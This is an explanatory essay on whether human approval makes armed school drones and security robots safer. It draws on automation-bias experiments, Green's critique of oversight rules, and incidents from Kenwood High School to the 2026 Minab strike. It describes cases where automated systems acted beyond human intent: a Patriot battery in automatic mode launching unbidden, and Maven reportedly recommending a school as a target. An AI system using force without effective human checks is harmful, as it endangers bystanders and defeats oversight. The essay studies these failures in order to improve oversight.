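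| Software's error rate (p) | Errors caught (c) | Correct choices overridden (w) | Error rate after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 3% | 5.85% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 3.95% |
| 5% | 80% | 3% | 3.85% |
| 20% | 40% | 3% | 14.4% |
| 1% | 40% | 3% | 3.57% |

The same person's checks can reduce errors or add to them, depending on how often the software is wrong. If the software errs 20% of the time, the person has many mistakes to catch, and the error rate falls to 14.4%. With an initial error rate of 1%, the person has few mistakes to catch and many correct choices to spoil, so the error rate more than triples.

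### Weighing wrongful force against missed attackers

The formula weights all errors equally, so spraying an innocent student counts the same as failing to stop an attacker. A school should weight these two errors differently because they cause different harms to different people.

An approval rule applies only when the software proposes force. In the earlier example of 1,001 alerts, the detector flagged 10 innocent people and 0.99 attackers on average. If a person vetoed force against 40% of the flagged innocent people and 3% of the flagged attackers, they would spare 4 innocent people and let 0.03 attackers carry on, or about 135 innocent people spared for each attacker allowed to carry on.

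If each of those attackers shot three more people, as Purdue's average implies for one extra minute, the check would be worthwhile unless being shot was more than 45 times as bad as being sprayed or rammed. Some people might think being shot is that much worse than being sprayed with pepper gel alone. But the drone would not always have stopped the attacker, and if it succeeded half the time, the threshold would be 90 times. This calculation leaves out the seconds that approval takes, which make the check less worthwhile.

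A human check is less useful if the detector is far more accurate. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the detector would flag one innocent person for every ten attackers. The same person checking its decisions would then spare about 1.3 innocent people for each attacker they let carry on, a trade few parents would accept. A check is therefore most valuable when most of the people flagged are innocent, as they probably would be in schools.

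A school can also choose which error to reduce. Suppose two people judge each proposal independently, with the same c and w as before. If either can veto, they stop 64% of the wrong proposals and 5.9% of the right ones. If both must agree to veto, they stop 16% of the wrong proposals and 0.1% of the right ones. When 5% of proposals are wrong, letting either person veto raises the total error rate to 7.4%, while requiring both lowers it to 4.3%. The total error rate is a poor way to choose between these rules, because letting either person veto protects innocent people much better.

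### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a machine's wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert. An approval rule cannot prevent the second error, because if the software fails to detect an attacker, there is no proposal to approve. Someone has to be watching independently and be able to start a response.

Complacency is a related problem, in which people monitor a machine less carefully because it usually works. It arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, according to a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. A guard who watches a patrol robot while answering the phone would be at risk. The review also concluded that experts are susceptible to both problems, and that practice alone does not overcome complacency.

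In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first time automation fails after people have repeatedly seen it work. They distinguished wrong advice, which triggers automation bias, from missing advice, which exposes complacency. The first failure matters most for a school drone, because a pilot might approve hundreds of correct recommendations in training and first meet a wrong one in a real emergency.

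As software makes fewer mistakes, people may also catch a smaller share of them. In a 2016 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If c does fall as p falls, the condition for a useful check is harder to meet than the table suggests.

The out-of-the-loop problem is that a person who has to take over from a machine after watching it may have lost track of the situation or be out of practice. In one experiment, an expert system did part of a navigation task and then failed. People made decisions more slowly after the failure, and this delay was associated with poorer awareness of the situation. The most likely cause was that they had gone from doing the task to watching it. Giving them more control reduced the loss of awareness.

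*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment on arrangements between fully manual and fully automatic control. People did best in normal conditions when the computer carried out the actions, but they recovered less well when it failed. This is a drawback of letting software fly a drone while a person decides on force, because that person would probably be worse at taking the controls if the software flew the drone into a crowd.

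Research on automated cars gives an idea of how long people need to take over from a machine. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies, many with urgent requests, and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. A drone flying at 50 mph covers about 60 metres in 2.7 seconds. Drivers also get an alarm telling them to take over, while a supervisor with a veto often has to notice the problem first.

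Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments predict much about real control rooms. They have spent twenty years running realistic simulator studies of complex industrial processes, and they write that models of human performance were of little use in predicting the results. This is a good reason not to apply percentages from the experiments to a drone team. Testing the actual team also becomes more important, since a company could not rely on a model to show that its approval step works.

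### Advice from an unreliable robot

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiments that most closely resemble approving a robot's use of force. Participants role-played deciding whether a drone should fire a missile. They saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian.

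After the participants answered, a robot agreed or disagreed with them. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire. Each person did this 12 times. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, but they did not know its advice was random.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 American adults online |
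| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, participants did worse than if they had guessed. When the robot agreed with them, they kept their answer about 98% of the time and became more confident, although its agreement gave no information about whether they were right.

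The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. When the machine only displayed its answer in a text box, people still changed their identification in 65.1% of disagreements. Participants who thought the robot was intelligent deferred to it more often. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85.

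Participants were less likely to change a correct answer than a wrong one, which suggests they did not defer blindly. They were also less likely to change their minds about civilians than about enemies. This second result is mildly reassuring for schools because it suggests that people are more reluctant to follow advice to attack than advice to hold back.

Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made the task hard so that people would be unsure, and they acknowledge that it does not resemble real military procedures. Participants had to remember a symbol that had vanished, whereas a pilot can keep looking at a student's hands. Participants also never learned whether the robot had been right, so they could hardly discover that it was useless. These conditions probably exaggerate how often a trained pilot with a clear picture would give way to the robot. They better match the situation of a pilot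 who has glimpsed a dark object in a frozen video and cannot look again.

The experiment also did not test a veto, because the person answered first and the robot commented afterwards. Under an approval rule, the software usually chooses first. That order might encourage even more deference, since the person would have no answer of their own to defend.

### Who resists wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task where the evidence was usually visible. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as tail shape. An AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

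People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. Those rounds include ones where the advice agreed with them. Random advice on a yes-or-no question should contradict people about half the time, so they probably gave way in somewhat under half of the disagreements. That is less than the 58% to 67% in the drone experiments, but still a lot for random advice.

A little knowledge of AI seemed to make people more suggestible. The chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% in the middle of the range, and 16% among those with the most. It was also lower among people who were better at the task: 18% for those who got every practice round right, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

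Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as well tested rather than untested, while the description made little difference to the public.

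Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference. That is plausible, but the experiment did not assign anyone to training. The cadets volunteered, and they took the test three years after the public did. They also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, barely above chance. The adjustment for practice scores may not remove all of that advantage. For a drone company, the finding supports choosing people who can recognise a gun on video at least as much as it supports teaching them about AI.

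The cadets were no better at accepting correct advice. The paper classes 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's as rejections of it. However, the number of trials is about what one would expect if the count covered every easy round with AI advice. The "rejections" may therefore include cases where a person's first answer already agreed with the AI, so these percentages could greatly overstate distrust and are unsuitable as w in the formula.

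People may also trust a machine about one question and not about another. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions with ethical dilemmas, reports that participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by the robot described following it blindly. These are self-reports, and the drone experiments show that people can defer a great deal while believing that they have decided for themselves. But the two findings are compatible, because a pilot might reject software's opinion on whether force is justified and still accept its claim that a student is holding a gun. If that claim is wrong, accepting it could be enough to get the student hurt.

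### Designs that reduce the bias

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding may increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

Some designs make people think before they see the software's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several of these with 199 people choosing ingredients for healthy meals. The designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but people liked them least. Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying similar methods for decisions about force. But their participants had answered before the robot spoke, and most still changed their answers when the robot gave a different one. Answering first probably reduces overreliance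 only if people have good evidence for their answer.

A stronger design for an armed drone would hide the software's choice of suspect from one member of the team. That person would watch the video without any markings and report who was armed and what they were holding. The pilot could use force only if the report matched the software's choice. This would take a few seconds longer, and the person and the software might still mistake the same phone for a gun. But it would prevent a common cause of error, in which a person sees a box around a student and looks for reasons to believe the student is armed.

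Operators can also do the task by hand from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as a well-established way to prevent complacency. This would be simple to arrange in a simulator, where a pilot could fly some searches without help from software.

Practising without a machine may not undo a bias that people have already learned from it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after its help ended. They even applied the bias to images that did not clearly belong to either category. If a gun detector wrongly flagged Black students more often than others, its operators might keep making the same error after it was replaced. Training should show operators the correct answer after each exercise, so that they learn from the evidence rather than from the software.

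### Approval compared with direct piloting

These experiments apply mainly to people who approve or veto a machine's choice. A pilot who searches a corridor and finds an armed student has no machine recommendation to defer to. Flying the drone also keeps the pilot involved in the task, so the out-of-the-loop problem should be smaller. Holbrook's 58% and 67% therefore don't give the error rate of the pilots at Deltona, who choose the target themselves.

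But piloting does not completely remove the problem. A camera alert may lead the pilot to expect a gun, and a colleague may already have marked the wrong boy as the attacker. Horowitz and Kahn found that when advisers were well tested, people changed their answers most often for the human analyst. A pilot could therefore defer to the threat tracker much as they would to software. The company could reduce this risk by having the pilot check what the person is holding before hearing the tracker's opinion, if there is time.

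None of these experiments compared a security robot whose pilot decides on force with one that decides by itself. They tested how people respond to advice, so they cannot show which robot would injure fewer innocent people or stop more attackers. The staged school test proposed earlier for piloted drones could make that comparison directly if it also included a drone that needs human approval and a fully autonomous one.

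### Green's argument against relying on oversight rules

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 40 such policies. His argument has three steps:

1. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms, but the evidence suggests that they cannot do what the policies ask.
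2. The rules nevertheless make people feel safe, so agencies can adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them.
3. When an algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can point to the overseer and avoid responsibility.

Green and Kak (2021), in *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, find it ironic that agencies promised algorithms would make up for people's weaknesses, then asked people to make up for the algorithms' weaknesses. Overseers may also have too little time. Green noted that people who review banned Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule, according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

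The argument applies quite well to an armed drone that gives a person two seconds to approve each use of force. A school board that would never accept an autonomous drone might accept the same software if the vendor promised this approval step. If the person nearly always approved, the promise would have changed the board's vote without making students much safer.

One reply is that the first step is too general. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, so how well people oversee a machine depends on who they are and what they have to do. A pilot with a clear view of an unarmed student may well stop a mistake. Green could answer that most policies assume oversight will work without requiring the conditions it needs.

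Another reply is that a poor check may still be better than none. In the earlier example, vetoing only 40% of wrong proposals could spare many innocent people. An approval rule also prevents the drone from using force when nobody responds, which matters more for a weapon than for software that sorts applications. This is a good reply if the school would have the drone anyway, but not if it installed the drone because of the approval rule. The proper comparison is then with a school that has no such drone.

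Green (2021) still wants algorithms to be supervised, but he wants institutions to do more of that work before anyone uses them. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan democratically. Such a review can go wrong, as it did when San Francisco briefly approved lethal police robots, although public pressure helped to reverse that decision.

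For a school drone with an approval step, the first stage would measure c and w with the actual pilots and software. This would take many trials, because if pilots wrongly vetoed 2% of correct proposals, a test with 100 correct proposals would produce only about two vetoes, too few to tell a 2% rate from a 4% rate. Staged video would make a thousand trials affordable, and the company could mix in wrong proposals without warning the pilots. A district that has not seen such results has no good reason to count the approval step as a safeguard.

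## What deployed systems show

Few districts have trial results of that kind. Real incidents are a weaker substitute, but investigators and reporters have documented some well enough to compare who or what was in control, what the person could see, how long they had, and whether their involvement changed the outcome. In several cases, the right information already existed but did not reach the person about to act.

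### Two false alarms in schools

On October 20, 2025, gun-detection software flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen on a school camera while he was chatting with friends after football practice outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, and found only a Doritos bag (Griffin, *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, 2025).

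The software, Omnilert, only raises an alert. Trained staff in the district's safety office then decide whether to call the police, and that evening they decided not to. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert sent the alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
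- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, who called the local precinct.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon.

The principal did not notice that the alert had been cancelled until after police had cleared the grounds. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. Someone zooming in on a phone screen could easily overlook a second text cancelling the alert.

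The principal called 11 minutes after the reviewers had finished, so lack of time was not the problem. The human check worked, but another person unknowingly undid it. The inspector general recommended that all staff use the Omnilert app, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that the district reconsider how many people receive them. Fifteen people received this one, ten of them in the police department. Sending alerts to fewer people would make a repeat less likely, but it would also remove a chance to catch a real gun that the reviewers had wrongly dismissed. It seems better to keep the extra recipients and put the cancellation on top of the image, where it is hard to miss.

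Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, because the software detects a moving object, not a person's race or gender. But software that ignores race can still work less well on dark-skinned people, as some automatic taps do, so ruling out bias would require comparing error rates.

In the Kenwood case, the district's software had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If the software had called the police by itself, officers would have gone to schools thousands of times. This is good evidence that reviewers prevent many needless police visits, even though their decision failed to protect Allen. The figures do not show how many of the alerts that required a call involved real guns, or whether reviewers ever dismissed an alert about a real gun.

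On December 9, 2025, human review failed to stop a false alarm at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. A system made by the company ZeroEyes flagged a student holding a clarinet like a rifle. An employee with military or police experience reviews each image before the company alerts anyone. The alert still went out, the school locked down, and an officer searched classrooms before dispatchers told him that a closer look at the images suggested a band instrument, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025).

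WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) explained that the student was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a dress-up day, a detail from the police report that makes the mistake easier to understand. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, denied that there had been an error and said it was better to send police than not to. He added that school and police officials want an alert even if the reviewer has "a fraction of a doubt". Chad Marlow of the ACLU thinks the pressure on reviewers comes from the machine, because a person told that there is a gun and that seconds count will lean towards calling the object a weapon.

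Both explanations are plausible, but they have different remedies. If reviewers forward doubtful images because of automation bias, meaning the software has swayed them, better training or a blind second opinion might help. If they do so because their customers want it, training will change little. Forwarding doubtful images would be a very poor policy for deciding whether to spray or ram someone. It is defensible when an alert only sends an officer to look, although Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warns that false reports cause alarm fatigue and bring armed police into schools to hunt for a shooter.

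The correction at Lawton Chiles took minutes, so a drone that met Mithril Defense's 15-second target would have reached the student first. Its pilot would have seen a figure in a tactical vest with something long at his shoulder. A pilot who waited and looked again might well have recognised the clarinet, but might not have if they treated the reviewer's approval as confirmation. This situation is plausible because the sheriff's office in Volusia County, where Deltona High School is, has also promoted this kind of detection.

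Detection software can also miss a gun. In January 2025 a 17-year-old killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville. The school had a different detection system, which did not detect his weapon because he was too far from the cameras.

### Patrol robots and the people behind them

In July 2016, a K5 patrol robot collided with 16-month-old Harwin Cheng at the Stanford Shopping Center in California. The K5 is five feet tall and weighs 300 pounds, according to *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016). The boy had a scrape and a bruise but no serious injury.

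The company and the boy's mother disagree about what happened. Knightscope (2016), the manufacturer, reported that the robot veered to avoid the boy, that he ran backwards into it, and that it then stopped. It also reported that the robot's sensors registered no vibration and that its motors did not stall as they would against an obstacle. The company said the robot's video did not show the machine knocking the boy down, according to KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*. The mother, Tiffany Teng, said the machine kept moving while her son lay face down, and that it ran over his foot, according to The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016).

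Whether a human supervisor would have helped depends on whose account is right. If the robot had already stopped, a supervisor could not have helped. If it kept going over the boy's foot, an attentive supervisor with a stop button might have prevented some of the injury, but at about 1 mph (0.45 metres per second) the robot would have travelled another 0.9 metres during even a two-second reaction. A bumper that reliably detects a small child would be quicker than any supervisor, so this is one of the few cases in which better automation is the obvious remedy.

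In 2019 Cogo Guebara saw a fight in a park in Huntington Park, California, and pressed the emergency button on a K5 security robot marked "POLICE". The robot told her to step out of the way and continued along its route, pausing at times to ask visitors to keep the park clean. Her companion called 911. NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) reported that the button was not yet connected to the police and that calls went instead to Knightscope, the robot's maker. Only Knightscope could see the robot's live video.

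Guebara had reasonably assumed that the robot's button connected to someone. The police chief said the department was not advertising the button because it was still working out its procedures, but the robot was already in the park, with no signs explaining what it could do. A Knightscope executive confirmed that public uncertainty about the robot's abilities was part of how it deterred crime. Uncertainty that may deter a thief also misleads a person who needs help. A button wired to the police dispatcher would have been enough, without the robot making any judgement. It is unclear how much this would have helped the woman who left on a stretcher, because the fight was over by the time the ambulance took her away.

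### Police robots with an operator

People had far more control in Dallas in 2016. The robot was a Remotec Andros, which an operator drives by remote control using a camera (Congressional Research Service, 2016). Police had negotiated for hours with the gunman, Micah Johnson, before using the robot. KUT's *Dallas officers who killed July 7 gunman face no charges* reports that the police chief, David Brown, later said they knew they had the right man because he had asked how many officers he had hit and said he wanted to kill more. A grand jury did not charge the officers.

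Hours of talking settled who he was, but Brown said his officers improvised the plan in 15 or 20 minutes. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot*, which quotes him, found nothing in the department's 12 pages of training material to suggest that anyone had previously considered arming the robot. *What Happens When Your Bomb-Defusing Robot Becomes a Weapon* (Lester, 2018) adds that Brown had asked for a plan that would put nobody else in the line of fire. Improvising may have been unavoidable that night, but it meant that the officers had no rule written in advance for when they could use the robot to kill.

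The robot placed the explosive behind a wall next to Johnson, so the operator may not have been able to see him when the explosive went off. SWAT team members have said they told Johnson the robot was bringing him a phone, according to iNFOnews. The lie may have kept him from shooting at the robot, but it also gives an armed person who knows about Dallas a reason to distrust any robot that offers a way to talk in a later standoff. Drone operators who hope to persuade a student to put down a gun need the student to trust the drone.

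Scherer thought that killing Johnson met the usual standard for lethal force. The identification of Johnson seems beyond serious doubt, but it is harder to judge whether police could have waited longer. Human control of the robot in Dallas gave police time to establish whom they were about to kill, though people who think police should never kill by robot would still object.

The standoff in Lubbock, Texas, in 2024 was less extreme. An officer shot Felix Delarosa, who was in a hotel room, before police sent for the bomb squad's robot, according to The Nightly's *Police robot outsmarts suspect and runs him over during standoff in Texas*. Delarosa threw a sheet over the robot. The operator shook it off and fired tear gas into the room, and several minutes later Delarosa crawled out through the broken window. The operator then drove the robot on top of him until the SWAT team moved in. The standoff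 lasted nearly two hours, according to Counter-IED Report's *Texas*.

The operator dealt well with the sheet, though software not prepared for it might have failed. Driving the robot onto Delarosa is harder to defend. He was wounded and had just come out of a room full of tear gas, so it was justified only if he still posed a threat or was resisting. Supporters of remote force could fairly point out that the police fired a gun when an officer was exposed but not after the robot arrived. Critics could reply that the robot's operator used a kind of force few officers would use in person. One standoff cannot show which effect is more common.

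In both standoffs, the police knew who the suspect was and had minutes or hours to decide, and the robot moved slowly enough for the operator to change course. These are close to the best conditions for human control, so the standoffs are little evidence of how well a pilot would decide when coming round a corner at 50 mph.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system could track aircraft and direct missiles, but the captain made the decision to fire. He made it about 3 minutes 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat, according to the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

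The investigators found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing. Crew members, who were battling Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook it for a fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship. The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. This is the reverse of automation bias, because the crew disregarded correct data from a machine. The case does not show that Aegis should have made the decision, since its radar could not tell an airliner from a fighter.

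During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado, whose two crew members died. The British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile based on its flight path. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery had limited access to the wider picture of air traffic. The Patriot crew, who had trained to react quickly and trust the system, had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

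The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the incident in his book *Army of None* (2018). The Patriot system displayed a false missile track, and an officer ordered the battery to ready its launchers. The officer did not mean for it to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and launched as soon as the launchers were ready.

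One crew was in the loop and approved a wrong classification, while the other was on the loop and did not realise that its next step would start an attack. Requiring approval would probably have helped the second crew, because nobody had yet decided to fire. It did not help the first, which had no good independent way to find out that the "missile" was an aircraft.

### The strike on Minab

At a hearing of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, argued, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the person who makes the final decision may lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Among recent cases, that test is hardest to apply to the American missile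 strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026.

Counts of the dead in the Iran school strike range from 157 to at least 168, most of them children. The school was fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had belonged to the base until a wall separated them some time between 2013 and 2016. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the school had its own website.

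Reports agree that American records still listed the site as military. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, cites Bloomberg's account of a Pentagon inquiry. According to that account, an intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The American military also used Palantir's Maven platform during the campaign. Maven combines intelligence from many sources and ranks targets, and Military Times reports that it includes Anthropic's Claude model.

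Maven's role in this strike is less certain. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that unnamed officials told Bloomberg some personnel had relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to check targets. Palantir denied responsibility for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Former military officials told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame.

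Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The inquiry was still unpublished on October 23, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. No public evidence establishes that software chose to attack the school by itself. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time, but that figure does not explain the strike if the error was an old database entry, as reported.

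If the officials are right, the human check failed partly because people thought the software was doing it. Palantir has since built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that an automatic check was feasible. People could also have done the check. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, which 21 people could cover by working one eight-hour shift each. The reviewers would have needed to look at recent imagery or search for the site's name, because rereading the same database entry would have achieved nothing.

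An old error can mislead a drone pilot in the same way. If a school has turned a storeroom into a classroom and nobody has updated the company's digital replica, the whole team in Austin may misjudge where students are hiding unless one of them checks with a teacher.

### What incidents cannot show

Estimating how often robots injure people requires knowing how long they have operated as well as how many injuries they have caused. Knightscope said that by July 2016 its K5s had operated for more than 35,000 hours without any other reported incident. At one injury in 35,000 hours, a single robot patrolling day and night would hurt someone about once every four years. But with only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one injury in 6,000 hours to one in 1.4 million. The count may also be incomplete. The boy's parents said a guard had told them of an earlier injury, which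 might not have been counted as a reported incident.

Even a precise rate would be of limited use without a comparison, and nobody has published a matching figure for human-steered K5s or for guards walking through the same crowds.

Patriot units killed three airmen even though their error rate was probably tiny. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions in an area with some 60 Patriot units, so the units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. A company that installed armed drones in thousands of schools could face the same problem, because even a rare mistake would have many chances to occur.

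News coverage also distorts the comparison between people and software. Kenwood became news because a cancellation failed, while the district's other cancellations did not. A reader who knew only the news would greatly underestimate the reviewers, as well as a patrol robot that drove round a car park for a year without touching anybody. Companies can also keep failures quiet, especially when only they hold the video.

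Databases built from news reports have the same problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from news sources, according to the AI Incident Database. The OECD's *AI-Powered Emergency Response Drones Deployed at Deltona High School*, an AI-generated entry, lists the school drones as a hazard that has not yet caused harm. This is probably accurate so far, since the drones have never confronted a real attacker, but the entry would be the same if a drone had bruised a student during a drill and nobody had told a reporter.

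Military cases differ from civilian security in ways that make it wrong to use Patriot's error rate to predict a school drone's. An enemy tries to hide from the people aiming at him, and a missile crew may die if it waits. Soldiers are also allowed to attack some people because they belong to enemy forces, whereas a guard needs evidence of what the particular person is doing. The ways the checks failed are more likely to carry over, since a crew in any control room could be hurried and have no independent information.

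### Records that would allow a comparison

After a K5 fell into a water feature in Washington, D.C., in July 2017, Knightscope investigated using the robot's partly damaged "black box", its video and several days of on-site tests. The company concluded that the robot's software for detecting wheel slip had failed. Robots can therefore already record enough to explain some accidents, but similar records of uneventful use, held by someone other than the manufacturer, are missing.

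For each patrol, alert and drone launch, an operator should record:

- who or what controlled each function, and whether that changed during the incident;
- the picture as it appeared on the operator's screen, including any delay or frozen frames;
- the times of the alert, the software's recommendation, the person's decision and the robot's response;
- whether the person disagreed with the software, and what the suspected weapon turned out to be;
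- any injury, near miss or complaint, including those from drills.

An independent body should hold these records, publish the totals and check training. In Baltimore County, the inspector general received no attendance logs, so could not confirm that the district had trained its administrators in person before switching Omnilert on. Recording so much would create a privacy problem in a school. To reduce it, the operator could delete most uneventful video within days, keeping only the times and counts and a random sample of the video for auditors.

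These records would still not allow a fair comparison of human and autonomous control if schools used autonomous robots for easy jobs and pilots for difficult ones. A company could avoid this problem by running its software in the background while people stay in control. For every alert, the software would record whom it would have attacked and when, but it could not move the drone. Auditors could then compare its choices with the pilot's on the same events. The comparison would be imperfect because the pilot's flying determines what the camera shows, but the software's mistakes would not hurt anyone.

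Suppose pilots wrongly pick out an innocent person in 1% of alerts and the software does so in 2%. If the two erred independently, auditors would need about 2,300 alerts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A network of 5,000 schools with one alert each a month would produce that many in two weeks, while a network of 50 schools would need nearly four years. Real attacks are too rare to measure how often pilots or the software miss an attacker this way, so those rates would have to be measured in staged tests.

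An incident form could begin with the four questions used here. The table gives the answers for the cases above, marked "disputed" or "unclear" where the public record is insufficient.

| Case | Who or what was in control | What the person could see | Time available | Did the person change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenwood High School, 2025 | Software raised the alert; people decided on the response | The flagged image and video | Reviewers took 1 to 2 minutes; the principal called 13 minutes after the alert | Reviewers cancelled the alert, but the principal's call brought police anyway |
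| Lawton Chiles Middle School, 2025 | Software raised the alert; a company reviewer passed it on | A student in military costume holding a clarinet like a rifle | Probably seconds for the reviewer; minutes for the second look | Not at first; the second look led police to the clarinet |
| Stanford Shopping Center, 2016 | The robot | No remote operator appears in the accounts | A few seconds | No; the guardians reached the boy after the collision |
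| Huntington Park, 2019 | The robot, on a set route | Police could not see the robot's video | Minutes | The robot's button did not bring police; a bystander called 911 |
| Dallas, 2016 | A remote operator, under the police chief's orders | Camera video; view of the gunman at the end unclear | Hours of negotiation, 15 to 20 minutes of planning | Yes; people chose and carried out the killing |
| Lubbock, 2024 | A remote operator | Camera video, which a sheet blocked for a time | Nearly two hours in all | Yes; the operator chose the tear gas and drove onto the man |
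| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The captain, with data from Aegis | Correct altitude data, but wrong reports from the crew | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Yes; he ordered the attack on the airliner |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Software classified the target; the crew approved | A false "missile" label and little of the wider picture | About 1 minute | No; the crew accepted the wrong label |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Software, in automatic mode | A false missile track | Almost none once the launchers were ready | Yes, by accident; the order to get ready set off the launch |
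| Minab, 2026 | People had formal authority; Maven's part is disputed | An outdated record that listed a military site | Unclear, but the pace of the assault shortened it | No one stopped the strike; who checked the target is unclear |
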